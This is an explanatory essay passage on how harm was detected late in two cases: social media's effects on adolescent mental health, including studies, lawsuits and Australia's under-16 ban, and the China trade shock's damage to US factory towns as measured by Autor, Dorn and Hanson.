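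Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, warned in a 2017 article for *The Atlantic*, "Have Smartphones Destroyed a Generation?", that smartphones were harming teenagers. She noted that many trends in teenagers' lives changed sharply around 2012, about when the share of Americans with a smartphone passed half, and that teenagers who spent more time on screens were less happy. Neither observation shows that smartphones were the cause, since many things changed around 2012 and unhappy teenagers may spend more time online. By the time the article appeared, most American teenagers already had smartphones, so it was largely too late to restrict them easily.

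Meanwhile, Meta was collecting its own evidence. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The underlying finding was narrower, since the 32 percent who said Instagram made them feel worse were a share of girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Meta replied that on 11 of 12 problems, all except body image, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both claims rely on teenagers to judge what caused their own feelings, which is hard for anyone.

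A court filing that became public in November 2025 described stronger evidence, from a 2020 study by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen of what happens when people stop using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project. The company says the method was flawed, while the plaintiffs suing it say it buried the result. The break lasted only a week, and participants knew they were taking it, so they may have reported feeling better because they expected to. Even so, Meta could run such a test in weeks, while outside researchers needed years and large grants. That gap is part of why Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias argue that research on digital harms moves too slowly.

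### What the main studies found

The best-known skeptical result comes from Orben, now a psychologist at Cambridge, and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), they used three large surveys covering about 355,000 teenagers in the United States and Britain. Analysts of such surveys have many choices to make, such as which questions count as well-being and which background factors to adjust for, so Orben and Przybylski ran the analysis in thousands of defensible ways and compared the results. Technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. At that level, a teenager whose use was one standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ from one another) above average would tend to have well-being about 0.06 standard deviations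 below average. Eating potatoes had a similar association with well-being, and wearing glasses had a more negative one.

Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, objected that this analysis lumped television and gaming with social media, and boys with girls. For social media and girls alone, they put the correlation at roughly 0.15 to 0.20. That would account for 2 to 4 percent of the variation, still a small share but five to ten times as large as the analysis had found.

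Studies that follow the same children over time can at least check whether heavier social media use came before depressive symptoms or after them. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children for three years from the age of nine or ten. When a child's social media use rose above their own usual level, their depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, while a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. But Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no evidence that heavier use led to later anxiety or depression. Both teams used large samples and similar logic, so the disagreement can't be explained simply by weak studies on one side.

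The strongest evidence of harm to a whole group comes from a staggered rollout, as in the Craigslist research. Facebook opened to American colleges one at a time between 2004 and 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin matched the opening dates at 775 colleges to a long-running student health survey, using colleges that did not yet have Facebook for comparison. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect that other research attributes to losing a job. The harm was greater among students whose other characteristics made them more prone to mental illness, and the economists found signs that it came from students comparing themselves unfavorably with other students. But these students were several years older than the teenagers in the current dispute, and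 they used an early version of Facebook on computers.

In most experiments, giving up social media improves people's well-being slightly. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) recruited about 2,700 adult Facebook users and paid a random group of them to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US elections. That group's well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. Allcott and another team ran a much larger experiment, with about 35,000 people, before the 2020 election and published it in 2025. Six weeks away improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users, compared with people who left for only one week. Among Instagram users, women under 25 gained the most.

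Results from smaller experiments vary more. Christopher Ferguson (2024) combined 27 of them and found an average effect that he couldn't distinguish from zero. Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch replied that Ferguson had mixed breaks from social media of about a day, when people may feel something like withdrawal, with breaks of several weeks. The objection is reasonable, but choosing which studies to count after seeing the results makes it easier to find a favorable answer. Hardly any of the experiments involved children under 16.

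In 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, warned that nobody could yet conclude that social media was safe enough for children. The same year, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advises the US government, reviewed much the same literature and concluded that it did not show that social media had changed adolescent health across the population. These statements are compatible because Murthy put the burden of proof on those who called social media safe, while the National Academies put it on those who said it caused harm.

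### Why the methods disagree

Averages can conceal serious harm to a minority. If 5 percent of users worsen by 0.6 standard deviations, which is a large deterioration, and the rest do not change, the average moves by

0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03.

Most researchers would call that negligible, but among 20 million teenagers it would mean a million who were much worse off.

Counting very distressed teenagers does not show whether harm is concentrated in a few or spread across everyone. On a bell curve, about 16 percent of people are more than one standard deviation above average distress. The concentrated harm in this example would raise that share by about 0.9 percentage points, while a worsening of 0.03 standard deviations for everyone would raise it by about 0.7 points. Researchers would need to follow individuals to tell these patterns apart.

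In a 2021 study, Patti Valkenburg and colleagues in Amsterdam tested whether averages hide differences between teenagers by questioning several hundred of them on their phones several times a day for three weeks. Social media use had little or no effect on self-esteem in the following hours for 88 percent of them, lowered it for 8 percent and raised it for 4 percent. This supports the idea that averages hide differences, but it doesn't show that social media makes some teenagers ill, because the study measured changes in self-esteem over only a few hours. A tiny average effect is also what one would expect if the effect were tiny for everybody.

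Findings also depend on how researchers measure use. Yunyu Xiao and colleagues (2025) followed 4,285 American children and separated compulsive use, such as feeling unable to stop, from total hours. Children whose compulsive use of social media rose over the years had about twice the risk of later suicidal behavior. Hours on screens at the start of the study did not predict suicidal behavior. The study does not prove that compulsive use causes the harm, since children who are already troubled may become compulsive users as a result, but it suggests that the usual survey question about hours could miss the people most at risk.

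Studies of individuals also miss harm that reaches a whole peer group. A girl without an account can still lose out if her friends stop meeting in person or if the class arranges its parties in a group chat. A simple model is

distress = a × (own use) + b × (classmates' use) + everything else.

Comparing heavy and light users in the same class measures only a, because their classmates' use is nearly the same, while comparing colleges with and without Facebook measures a + b. If a is 0.03 and b is 0.06, a survey within one school would find an effect of 0.03, when the technology's true effect on the school is 0.09.

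Experiments in which one person leaves a platform have a related weakness, because that person also loses touch with friends who stay. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American college students wanted $59 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks on their own, but would pay $28 to do so if most other students at their college left too. Those answers suggest that many people use TikTok mainly because everyone else does, and that individual experiments understate what they would gain if everyone left together.

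Group effects cannot explain every null result, however, because comparisons between countries also include b. In a 2023 study, Matti Vuorre and Przybylski found no sign that well-being fell as Facebook spread through 72 countries between 2008 and 2019. The study covered mostly adults and a single platform, so it is weak evidence about 13-year-old girls on Instagram, but a large and general effect on society should have been detectable in its data.

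### Haidt and his critics

Haidt made the fullest case for harm in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argues that between about 2010 and 2015 childhood moved from in-person play to life on a phone, and that this reduced children's sleep, attention and time with friends, encouraged compulsive use, and exposed girls in particular to constant comparison. Distress rose at about the same time in several rich countries. The rise appeared in behavior as well as in questionnaires. Emergency visits for self-harm by American girls aged 10 to 14 nearly tripled between 2009 and 2015, and recorded self-harm among British girls aged 13 to 16 rose 68 percent between 2011 and 2014. Haidt thinks the experiments, the college study and Meta's internal documents are all evidence of harm. He and Rausch put problematic use at about 10 percent of adolescents, or nearly 4 million Americans, and regard that alone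 as a public health emergency.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed the book in *Nature* and argued that the science did not support its central claim. Hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found none, or small and mixed ones. When they had found a link over time, it was often that young people who already had problems went on to use social media more. Odgers pointed to other possible causes in the United States, including the financial crisis, the opioid epidemic, school shootings and discrimination. She also worried that a false explanation would draw money and attention away from treatment. In a 2022 study of British data, Orben and colleagues found that among girls aged around 11 to 13 and boys aged around 14 to 15, heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later. Orben therefore accepts that some teenagers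 may be vulnerable at certain times, but doubts that the evidence supports a single claim about a generation.

Some of the increase may also reflect better record-keeping. Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie studied hospital visits by young people in New Jersey and found that new screening recommendations and a change in diagnostic codes accounted for much of the recorded rise in suicide-related visits. These changes can't explain the results of the school survey, which has used the same question since 1999, although teenagers may have become more willing to admit to sadness.

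Haidt disputes the economic explanation by pointing out that US unemployment fell steadily after 2010 while distress rose. Critics can reply that a child whose parents lost their home in 2009 may suffer for years. School shootings and opioids don't explain the increase in Britain well, because Britain didn't have much of either.

International data partly support both sides. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues found that loneliness at school rose in 36 of 37 countries between 2012 and 2018. But according to the *World Happiness Report 2024*, young people in central and eastern Europe became happier while young North Americans became less happy over roughly the same period, though both groups had smartphones. Haidt suggests that close families and religious communities protect children. He may be right, but each such exception makes the theory harder to test. Recent American figures also complicate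 the theory. According to a federal household survey, the share of 12- to 17-year-olds with a major depressive episode in the past year fell from about 21 percent in 2021 to 15 percent in 2024, without any comparable fall in social media use. Recovery from the pandemic probably explains part of the decline in depression.

### What the juries decided

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley, who said she had become addicted to their products as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and another $3 million in punitive damages. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay because a 1996 law shields platforms from responsibility for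 what their users post. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July. Such appeals commonly take a year or more.

The same month, in a suit brought by New Mexico's attorney general, a jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million. In August, a judge ruled that the company had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that the judge also ordered changes to the platforms, including a cap on the hours that people under 17 can spend on them. Meta said it would appeal, and it may not have to pay until a higher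 court rules.

The Los Angeles verdict is about one person. Under California's usual jury instructions, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause or the main one, and the jury only has to think it more likely than not. In cases about toxic chemicals, some American courts ask instead whether exposure at least doubled the risk. If exposure multiplies the risk by R, the share of cases among exposed people that it caused is

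(R − 1) / R,

which is more than half only when R is above 2. The average effects in studies of ordinary use come nowhere near that. Only findings about compulsive users, such as those of Xiao and colleagues, are close. The jury could therefore be right about Kaley, on the strength of evidence about her own life, even if social media does little to most teenagers. It could also be wrong about her while Haidt is right about the population.

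The New Mexico jury applied a consumer protection law, which is mainly about how a company treats and informs its customers, so its verdict is better evidence about Meta's conduct than about rates of depression. The judge's August ruling went further and found that the platforms' design had contributed to more depression, anxiety and self-harm among young people. That is a claim about a population, but the judge reached it by weighing evidence from two opposing parties rather than by conducting a scientific review, and a higher court may disagree.

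Settlements have since ended much of the litigation without testing the science further. In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen child-safety measures, ending a federal trial and settling the claims of 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Companies settle partly to avoid risk and bad publicity, so the sum doesn't measure the harm. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta also settled with two teenagers in late October, as the second Los Angeles trial was starting. That left Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant. Thousands of other lawsuits remain.

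### Australia's restriction

Since December 10, 2025, Australian law has required ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. In principle, the law is a better test of social media's effects than any experiment on individuals, because it removes whole groups of friends at once. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, notes that the case for the law drew on a government-commissioned study in which about 70 percent of the 10- to 15-year-olds who used social media had seen harmful content. That figure measures exposure and does not show how many became ill.

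The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, is evaluating the law with researchers at Stanford University. Its *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect with their answers about three months later. The figures for any use of social media, with or without an account, come from *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*, a summary by the civil-society project CADE.

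| Measure | Before | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children using any social media | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who think most of their peers use it | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used it in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Sleep, self-esteem, distress and well-being | – | no significant change |

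The lack of change in mental health is almost no evidence of whether social media is harmful. The share of children with accounts fell by only 10 percentage points. If losing an account improved a child's well-being by 0.2 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of Facebook's arrival at colleges, the average would rise by 0.02. A survey of 803 children could reliably detect only changes of about 0.1 or more, assuming each child's two scores are fairly similar. The two surveys also took place at different points in the school year, and there was no comparison group of children the law did not cover.

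So far, the law has mostly tested enforcement. The regulator counted about 4.7 million accounts removed, deactivated or restricted, according to the trade publication Social Media Today. That is more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15, yet four in ten still had an account. Half of the children who kept accounts said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age. *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of 408 adolescents, found similarly small changes. More than 85 percent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that 15 to 19 percent used fake accounts. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds.

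For *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) surveyed 365 young Australians in the six weeks before the law took effect. Of those who used social media, 75 percent planned to keep using it afterward. Users who had started younger reported more anxiety and depression. Age of first use explained about 5 percent of the variation in anxiety, but a survey taken at one moment can't show whether early use makes children anxious or anxious children start early. The sample was also fairly well-off and urban.

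The regulator plans larger surveys at 12 and 24 months. If 3,000 children answered both times, the smallest detectable change would drop to about 0.06 standard deviations. Even then, account holding would have to fall by nearly 30 percentage points before an effect of 0.2 became detectable. Other governments are acting before those results are available. In June 2026, Britain announced proposals for its own under-16 ban, to begin in early 2027 (Atherton, Hanckel and colleagues, *Young People and Social Media Bans*). A trial that Orben is helping to lead in Bradford, England, may give a clearer answer sooner, because researchers plan to limit the social media use of entire year groups of 12- to 15-year-olds and compare them with others. The first results should arrive in 2027.

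### Late detection or open question

The dispute combines two claims that should be judged differently. The first is that social media seriously harms a minority of young users, through compulsive use, sexual approaches by strangers or material about self-harm and dieting. The evidence for this is now good, but the harm was detected late. Meta's own surveys contained signs of it by 2019, and the public learned of them two years later from a former employee.

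The other claim, that social media caused most of the rise in teenage distress, is still unresolved. If sadness follows a bell curve, its increase among American girls from 36 to 53 percent between 2011 and 2023 corresponds to a shift of about 0.43 standard deviations. The effect of Facebook's arrival at colleges, 0.085 standard deviations, would account for a fifth of that shift. That would still be many girls, but the other four-fifths would need another explanation. Phones, recommendation algorithms and younger users could make the true effect several times larger. It could also be smaller if the effect on college students in 2005 doesn't apply to children who grew up with social media.

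Missing data only partly explains the delay. The student survey that Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used ran through 2008, and Facebook's arrival dates at the colleges were documented. Someone could have done a version of their study by 2009, two years before the pediatricians' warning and well before most teenagers had smartphones. It would have shown a modest harm to college students from a website that many adults still regarded as a fad. That might not have persuaded a legislature to act, but it would have been a good reason to start measuring younger children before nearly all of them had accounts and no comparison group was left.

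## Factory work moved to China: national averages hid the damage to towns

The harm that Chinese imports did to American factory towns is easier to measure than any harm social media may have done to teenagers, because governments count both jobs and imports by industry. US imports from China rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, in 2007 dollars. Economists call this surge, and its effect on American workers and towns, the China shock. National unemployment averaged only 4.6 percent in 2007, and few people had measured what was happening in the places most exposed to these imports. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) did so in *The China Syndrome*, which they first circulated in 2012, about two years after Chinese imports had leveled off.

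### What economists expected

Economists had known since a 1941 paper that trade with a country rich in labor can lower wages even while national income grows. Krugman (2019) recalls in *What Economists (Including Me) Got Wrong About Globalization* that he and others estimated in the 1990s how different wages would have been without manufactured imports from developing countries. Those imports were about 2 percent of rich countries' GDP, too little to change wages much. The economists concluded that the effect was real but modest, and academic interest faded.

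*The China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016), a review of the research, summarizes the consensus among economists around 2000 as three beliefs. Economists believed that trade had done little to shrink factory employment or widen inequality, that workers who lost their jobs to imports could readily find others, and that any remaining harm would fall on low-skilled workers everywhere, whatever their industry. The last belief gave economists a reason not to look at individual towns, since it implied that a furniture worker in Tennessee and a janitor in Seattle would feel the same slight pressure on their pay.

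Decent evidence supported the consensus. Manufacturing's share of American jobs peaked at 39 percent in 1944 and had been falling for decades before China exported much. Factories in rich countries were also replacing less-skilled workers with skilled ones, even though skilled workers were getting more expensive, which pointed to new technology as the cause.

But labor economists had already published findings that should have raised doubts. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) lists several. In 1993, Louis Jacobson and colleagues found that people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs tended to earn permanently less than similar workers. In 2000, John Bound and Harry Holzer found that less-educated workers were unlikely to leave a place after a downturn. Together these results imply that a factory town hit by imports would stay poor for a long time. The trade models of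 the day ruled out that outcome by assuming that workers moved easily between industries and regions.

### Containers, telephones and Chinese reform

Technology was only part of the cause. Shipping containers, which made it much cheaper to move goods between ships, trains and trucks, were decades old by 1990. Krugman thinks businesses took time to realize that containers let them move the labor-intensive stages of production overseas. Cheap telecommunications also helped. The trade economist Richard Baldwin has argued that they let a company run a distant factory closely enough to use its own know-how there.

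Most of the growth came from China, although any poor country with a port could use these technologies. Between 2000 and 2007, low-income countries' share of US imports rose from 15 to 28 percent, and China accounted for 89 percent of the increase. China differed from the others mostly in its policies. After Deng Xiaoping backed market reform in 1992, China expanded its special economic zones, where foreign companies could make goods for export with little interference, from 20 in 1991 to 150 in 2010. The government shut inefficient state factories, and some 250 million people moved from farms to cities. The government also let private firms export directly instead of through state intermediaries. According to one estimate in the 2016 review, China's manufactured exports in the 2000s would have been a third smaller without that last change.

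Containers and telephones made it practical to split production across an ocean, but Chinese politics largely determined when that happened and where the work went. Few people could have predicted those politics. In June 1989, weeks after the killings around Tiananmen Square, the *Wall Street Journal* predicted that Bangladesh, Thailand and Zimbabwe would grow fastest over the next 25 years and that China would lag.

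### Two forecasts before the vote

In 2000 Congress had to decide whether to give China permanent normal trade relations. Chinese goods already faced the same low tariffs as goods from most countries, but Congress could withdraw those tariffs each year. Making them permanent would ease China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules for most international trade.

The U.S. International Trade Commission published the official estimate in *Assessment of the Economic Effects on the United States of China's Accession* (1999). Its staff used a computable general equilibrium model, a large set of equations in which prices adjust until supply matches demand in every market. They compared the world economy of 1998 with and without the tariff cuts that China had offered in April 1999. In the model, the cuts raised US exports to China by 10.1 percent and imports from China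 by 6.9 percent. American GDP and wages changed by less than 0.05 percent. The worst-hit industry, footwear and leather, shrank by 1.9 percent.

The question made a small estimate almost certain, because the United States was not cutting its own tariffs and its trade with China came to less than 1 percent of GDP. The Commission's staff also lacked the data to quantify most of China's other trade barriers. In a separate calculation, they expected the end of quotas on Chinese clothing to raise China's share of US clothing imports by about 18 percentage points, to over 30 percent by 2010. They correctly identified clothing workers as one group of Americans who would suffer, but could not estimate how many would lose their jobs.

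Early in 2000, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to labor unions, published Scott's *The High Cost of the China-WTO Deal*, which warned that growing trade deficits with China could eliminate 817,000 jobs within a decade. In May, the institute's *China and the States* raised the estimate to at least 872,091 jobs lost by 2010, 742,201 of them in manufacturing.

Robert Scott started with 1999 data on trade with China, divided into 183 industries. He assumed that exports would grow by 10.1 percent a year and imports by 6.4 percent a year until 2010. He cited the Commission for both rates, although its summary gives 6.9 percent for imports. He then used a government table of how many jobs each industry's output supports, including jobs at its suppliers, to estimate that exports would create 276,221 jobs and imports would eliminate 1,148,313. He divided the losses among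 the states according to their share of each industry's workers.

The trouble is that the Commission's percentages were one-time changes. In its model, imports from China would end up 6.9 percent higher than they would otherwise have been, and stay there. Scott compounded the change for eleven years, which for imports gives

1.064¹¹ ≈ 1.98,

or nearly double. He knew the difference and defended his approach as putting a static forecast into a "dynamic context". Two economists who supported the deal, Gary Hufbauer and Daniel Rosen, called it an absurd extrapolation. They had a point. If one applies Scott's own ratio of jobs to trade to the one-time changes, imports eliminate about 75,000 jobs and exports create about 15,000, for a net loss of about 60,000. More than nine-tenths of his forecast came from the compounding. He also attributed all the growth in the deficit after 1999 to the deal,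 as though trade with China would otherwise have stood still.

Even so, Scott's figure was much closer to later estimates than anything a reader could have taken from the Commission's report. Researchers now estimate that Chinese imports eliminated about a million factory jobs between 1999 and 2011. The match was partly luck, because two errors pushed his forecast in opposite directions. His forecast of import growth was too low: he expected 98 percent in eleven years, and imports grew by about 170 percent in the seven years to 2007. His estimate of the jobs displaced by each dollar of imports was too high, because he assumed it would be the same in 2010 as in 1999, although rising productivity steadily reduces the number of workers behind each dollar of output. He also wrongly predicted that China would devalue its currency. China held the yuan steady against the dollar and then let it rise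 from 2005.

Scott was right to complain that the Commission had ignored the underlying trend, which turned out to matter far more than the deal's effect on tariffs. By his figures, imports from China had tripled between 1992 and 1999, growing by about 17 percent a year. Over the next seven years they grew by about 15 percent a year. Extending the earlier trend would have forecast imports better than either the Commission's model or Scott's borrowed growth rates.

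He had made similar warnings before. He estimated that trade deficits under the North American Free Trade Agreement had eliminated 440,000 American jobs by 1998, with losses in every state. Early research found that the agreement had little effect on local labor markets, but Jiwon Choi and colleagues reported in 2024 that the most exposed counties had lost jobs. An organization that opposes each trade deal on the same grounds is bound to be right about some of them, which is one reason people in 2000 found the China forecast easy to dismiss.

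### Measuring the damage town by town

Scott's method contained most of what was needed to find the vulnerable places. He expected Tennessee, which had about a fifth as many jobs as California, to lose nearly half as many to China. But a state is a large area, and his tables ranked states by total losses, which put big states at the top. Autor, Dorn and Hanson looked at 722 commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people both live and work, and divided each zone's share of the imports by its workforce. Their measure of a zone's exposure is

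exposure = Σ (zone's jobs in the industry ÷ national jobs in the industry) × (growth in US imports from China in that industry) ÷ (all jobs in the zone),

where Σ means adding up the results for every industry. The following two towns are invented. Each has 10,000 workers, 3,000 of them in factories.

| | Furniture | Food processing |
|---|---|---|
| National jobs | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Growth in imports from China | $2 billion | $100 million |
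| Jobs in Oakfield | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Jobs in Millbrook | 200 | 2,800 |

Oakfield has 1 percent of the country's furniture jobs, so the formula assigns it 1 percent of the new furniture imports, or $20 million. Its 0.2 percent of food-processing jobs adds $0.2 million. Dividing the total by 10,000 workers gives an exposure of $2,020 per worker. The same steps for Millbrook give $2 million plus $0.56 million, or $256 per worker. The towns have equally large factory workforces, but Oakfield's exposure is nearly eight times as high. In real commuting zones, too, manufacturing's share of local jobs explained less than a quarter of the differences in exposure, so a map of factory towns would not have reliably shown which ones were in danger.

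Exposure alone doesn't show that anyone lost a job, so Autor and colleagues compared it with changes in employment between 1990 and 2007. They had to account for two reasons imports can rise. China may become better at making furniture, or Americans may want more of it. In a housing boom, Chinese imports and Oakfield's own factories could grow together, and a simple comparison would make the imports look harmless.

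To isolate import growth that originated in China, they looked at what China sold in the same years to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Denmark. Cheaper production in Guangdong would increase Chinese furniture sales in both Denmark and America, while an American housing boom would not increase them in Denmark. They used only the part of US import growth that these foreign sales predicted. They also used each zone's mix of industries from ten years earlier, in case local firms had already shrunk in anticipation of the competition. In the simple comparison, an extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade was associated with a fall of 0.17 percentage points in the share of working-age people with factory jobs. With the correction, the fall was 0.60 points.

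The $1,764 gap in exposure between the invented towns implies that factory employment would fall by about 1.05 percentage points more in Oakfield than in Millbrook. If each town has 15,000 people of working age, Oakfield would lose about 160 more factory jobs.

The method would fail if something other than China hit the same industries in all the rich countries at once, such as a new machine that replaced furniture workers everywhere. Autor and colleagues could not rule this out, but their estimate stayed between 0.51 and 0.68 when they left out computers, steel and cement, or clothing and textiles. They also found little sign that the zones later hit by Chinese imports had already been losing factory jobs faster than others in the 1970s and 1980s, which makes it less likely that the later losses simply continued an earlier decline.

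Contrary to the old consensus, most displaced workers neither found other work nor moved away. For each $1,000 of exposure, the share of adults with factory jobs fell by 0.60 percentage points, while the share unemployed rose by 0.22 points and the share outside the labor force rose by 0.55. Employment outside manufacturing did not rise to compensate, and the population barely changed.

Some of the affected workers went onto disability benefits. In exposed zones, the dollar increase in disability payments was more than thirty times the increase in payments under Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US program for workers who lose their jobs to imports. An official who monitored only the trade program would have concluded that little was wrong. Each $1,000 of import exposure cut annual wage income by about $549 per adult, and all government benefits together offset about $58 of that loss.

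### How many jobs, and for how long

The 2013 study attributed a loss of about 1.5 million factory jobs between 1990 and 2007 to China's growing strength in exports. Daron Acemoglu and several colleagues, including Autor, Dorn and Hanson, later estimated the losses from 1999 to 2011. According to the 2016 review, they first estimated that industries competing directly with Chinese goods lost 560,000 jobs. When a furniture factory closes, the firms that sell it lumber and fabric also lose business. Counting suppliers raised the loss to 985,000 jobs in manufacturing and 2.0 million in the whole economy. A separate estimate based on commuting zones, which also included the effect of laid-off workers spending less in local shops, was 2.4 million.

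Even 2.4 million jobs lost over twelve years came to less than 2 percent of American employment, and new jobs elsewhere could easily hide the loss in national totals. American factories lost 5.8 million jobs in that period, of which Chinese competition accounted for 985,000, or about a sixth.

In 2019, nearly a decade after Chinese imports stopped growing, the most exposed places still had fewer factory jobs, lower employment rates and lower incomes, according to the economist Marianne Bertrand's summary, in *Comments and Discussion*, of a 2021 follow-up study by Autor, Dorn and Hanson. Even on generous assumptions about how much Americans saved from cheaper goods, more than 5 percent of the population may have ended up with lower real incomes, though most of the others probably gained.

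By 2025 the same economists and two colleagues could follow individual workers through government earnings records. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) reports that in exposed places, new jobs outside manufacturing had fully replaced the lost factory jobs by 2013 and outnumbered them afterward. But hardly any of the new jobs went to former factory workers. Most went to people taking their first American job, disproportionately women, young Hispanic Americans, immigrants and college graduates. Many of the jobs were in shops, restaurants, clinics and schools, and about two-thirds of the growth was in the lowest-paid third of jobs.

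Most of the original factory workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, on lower pay than they would otherwise have earned. They became less likely to move away than similar workers elsewhere, the opposite of what economists had expected. Only the best-paid third had essentially caught up by 2019. The share of local people with jobs also stayed low, because the population grew faster than employment.

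A town can recover while the people hurt by the shock do not, and job counts by place don't show whether those people recovered. Layoffs also accounted for less of the decline in factory employment than one might expect. 56 percent of the long-run fall came from fewer young people entering manufacturing, so hiring would have been a useful leading indicator.

### Disputes over the size of the loss

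Comparing towns shows which lost more, but not how much the country lost. If Oakfield ends up 160 jobs behind Millbrook, it may have lost 160 while Millbrook lost none, or lost 60 while Millbrook gained 100. The estimate of 2.4 million largely assumes that trade with China did not create jobs in the least exposed places. In 2019, Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro dropped that assumption and built a model of the whole economy in which workers can move, with some difficulty. They put the loss at about 550,000 factory jobs between 2000 and 2007, and found that the country gained overall. Their model also depends on assumptions about how easily people move, which the earlier trade models got wrong. The later evidence that few workers left exposed towns favors models with less movement.

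Bertrand also objects that the exposure formula leaves out American exports to China, which grew too, though by only about a quarter as much as imports. She adds that it ignores American firms that hired more people because Chinese parts were cheaper, and cites a 2018 study by Zhi Wang and colleagues in which those gains outweigh the losses. Autor, Dorn and Hanson subtracted exports in their 2013 paper and got similar results. In 2016 they reported that neither they nor another team had found any increase in employment from cheaper inputs. The two sides measure the use of Chinese parts differently, and the disagreement is unresolved.

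She also points out that American factory jobs disappeared mainly in two bursts, around the recessions that began in 2001 and 2007, while Chinese imports rose smoothly. This is a fair challenge to the claim that China caused most of the national decline, but a weaker one to the comparison between towns. A company that has been losing customers for years may wait for a recession to close a plant, and the 2013 study found an effect in the 1990s, before either recession. The second recession may well help explain why the damage lasted so long, because it struck many of the same places and left homeowners unable to sell and move.

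Writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, have mostly disputed what the research implies for policy. Scott Lincicome argued there in 2020 that Congress's vote changed little, since China had enjoyed normal American tariffs for two decades, and that a refusal would not have saved most of the jobs. The counterargument is that the yearly renewals were a real threat, because without them tariffs on Chinese goods would have jumped from an average of about 3 percent to 37 percent. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found that American industries where this gap was widest lost more jobs after the threat ended. The permanent arrangement probably made the surge in imports larger, but exposed towns were already losing jobs to China in the 1990s, when Congress still voted every year.

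Cato also compares the losses with normal U.S. job turnover. Employers lay off or dismiss about 20 million people a year, and 2.4 million jobs lost over twelve years averages 200,000 a year, or 1 percent of that. The arithmetic is right, but the two figures measure different things. Most of the 20 million find other jobs nearby because other employers are hiring. The 2.4 million is an estimate of jobs that were not replaced at the time, and those losses were concentrated in particular towns.

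The damage to exposed towns and their factory workers is well established. The national total is much less certain because it depends on what one assumes about places the imports hardly touched.

### When someone could have known

The data needed for an early version of the study existed about ten years before the study was published. The Census Bureau published jobs by county and industry every year. Detailed trade figures for the United States and the eight comparison countries went back to 1991, and Charles Tolbert and Molly Sizer had published the map of commuting zones by 1996. The last data to become available were the detailed records from the 2000 census, which came out around 2003.

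Anyone who ran the calculation then would have found an effect on factory employment. Using only the years from 1990 to 2000, Autor and colleagues estimated that an extra $1,000 of imports per worker reduced factory employment by 0.89 percentage points, with a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 0.18. An effect nearly five times its standard error is very unlikely to be chance. This estimate did not adjust for how much manufacturing each zone had to begin with, so a skeptic in 2003 could have blamed the general decline of factories. But the adjustment needs no extra data, and the test on earlier decades would also have helped answer the skeptic.

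The study attributes the loss of 1.5 million factory jobs through 2007 to China, and about 980,000 of those losses came after 2000. A warning in 2003 would have come too late to affect the vote in Congress or help anyone who lost a job in the 1990s, but early enough to help many of the workers who lost theirs later.

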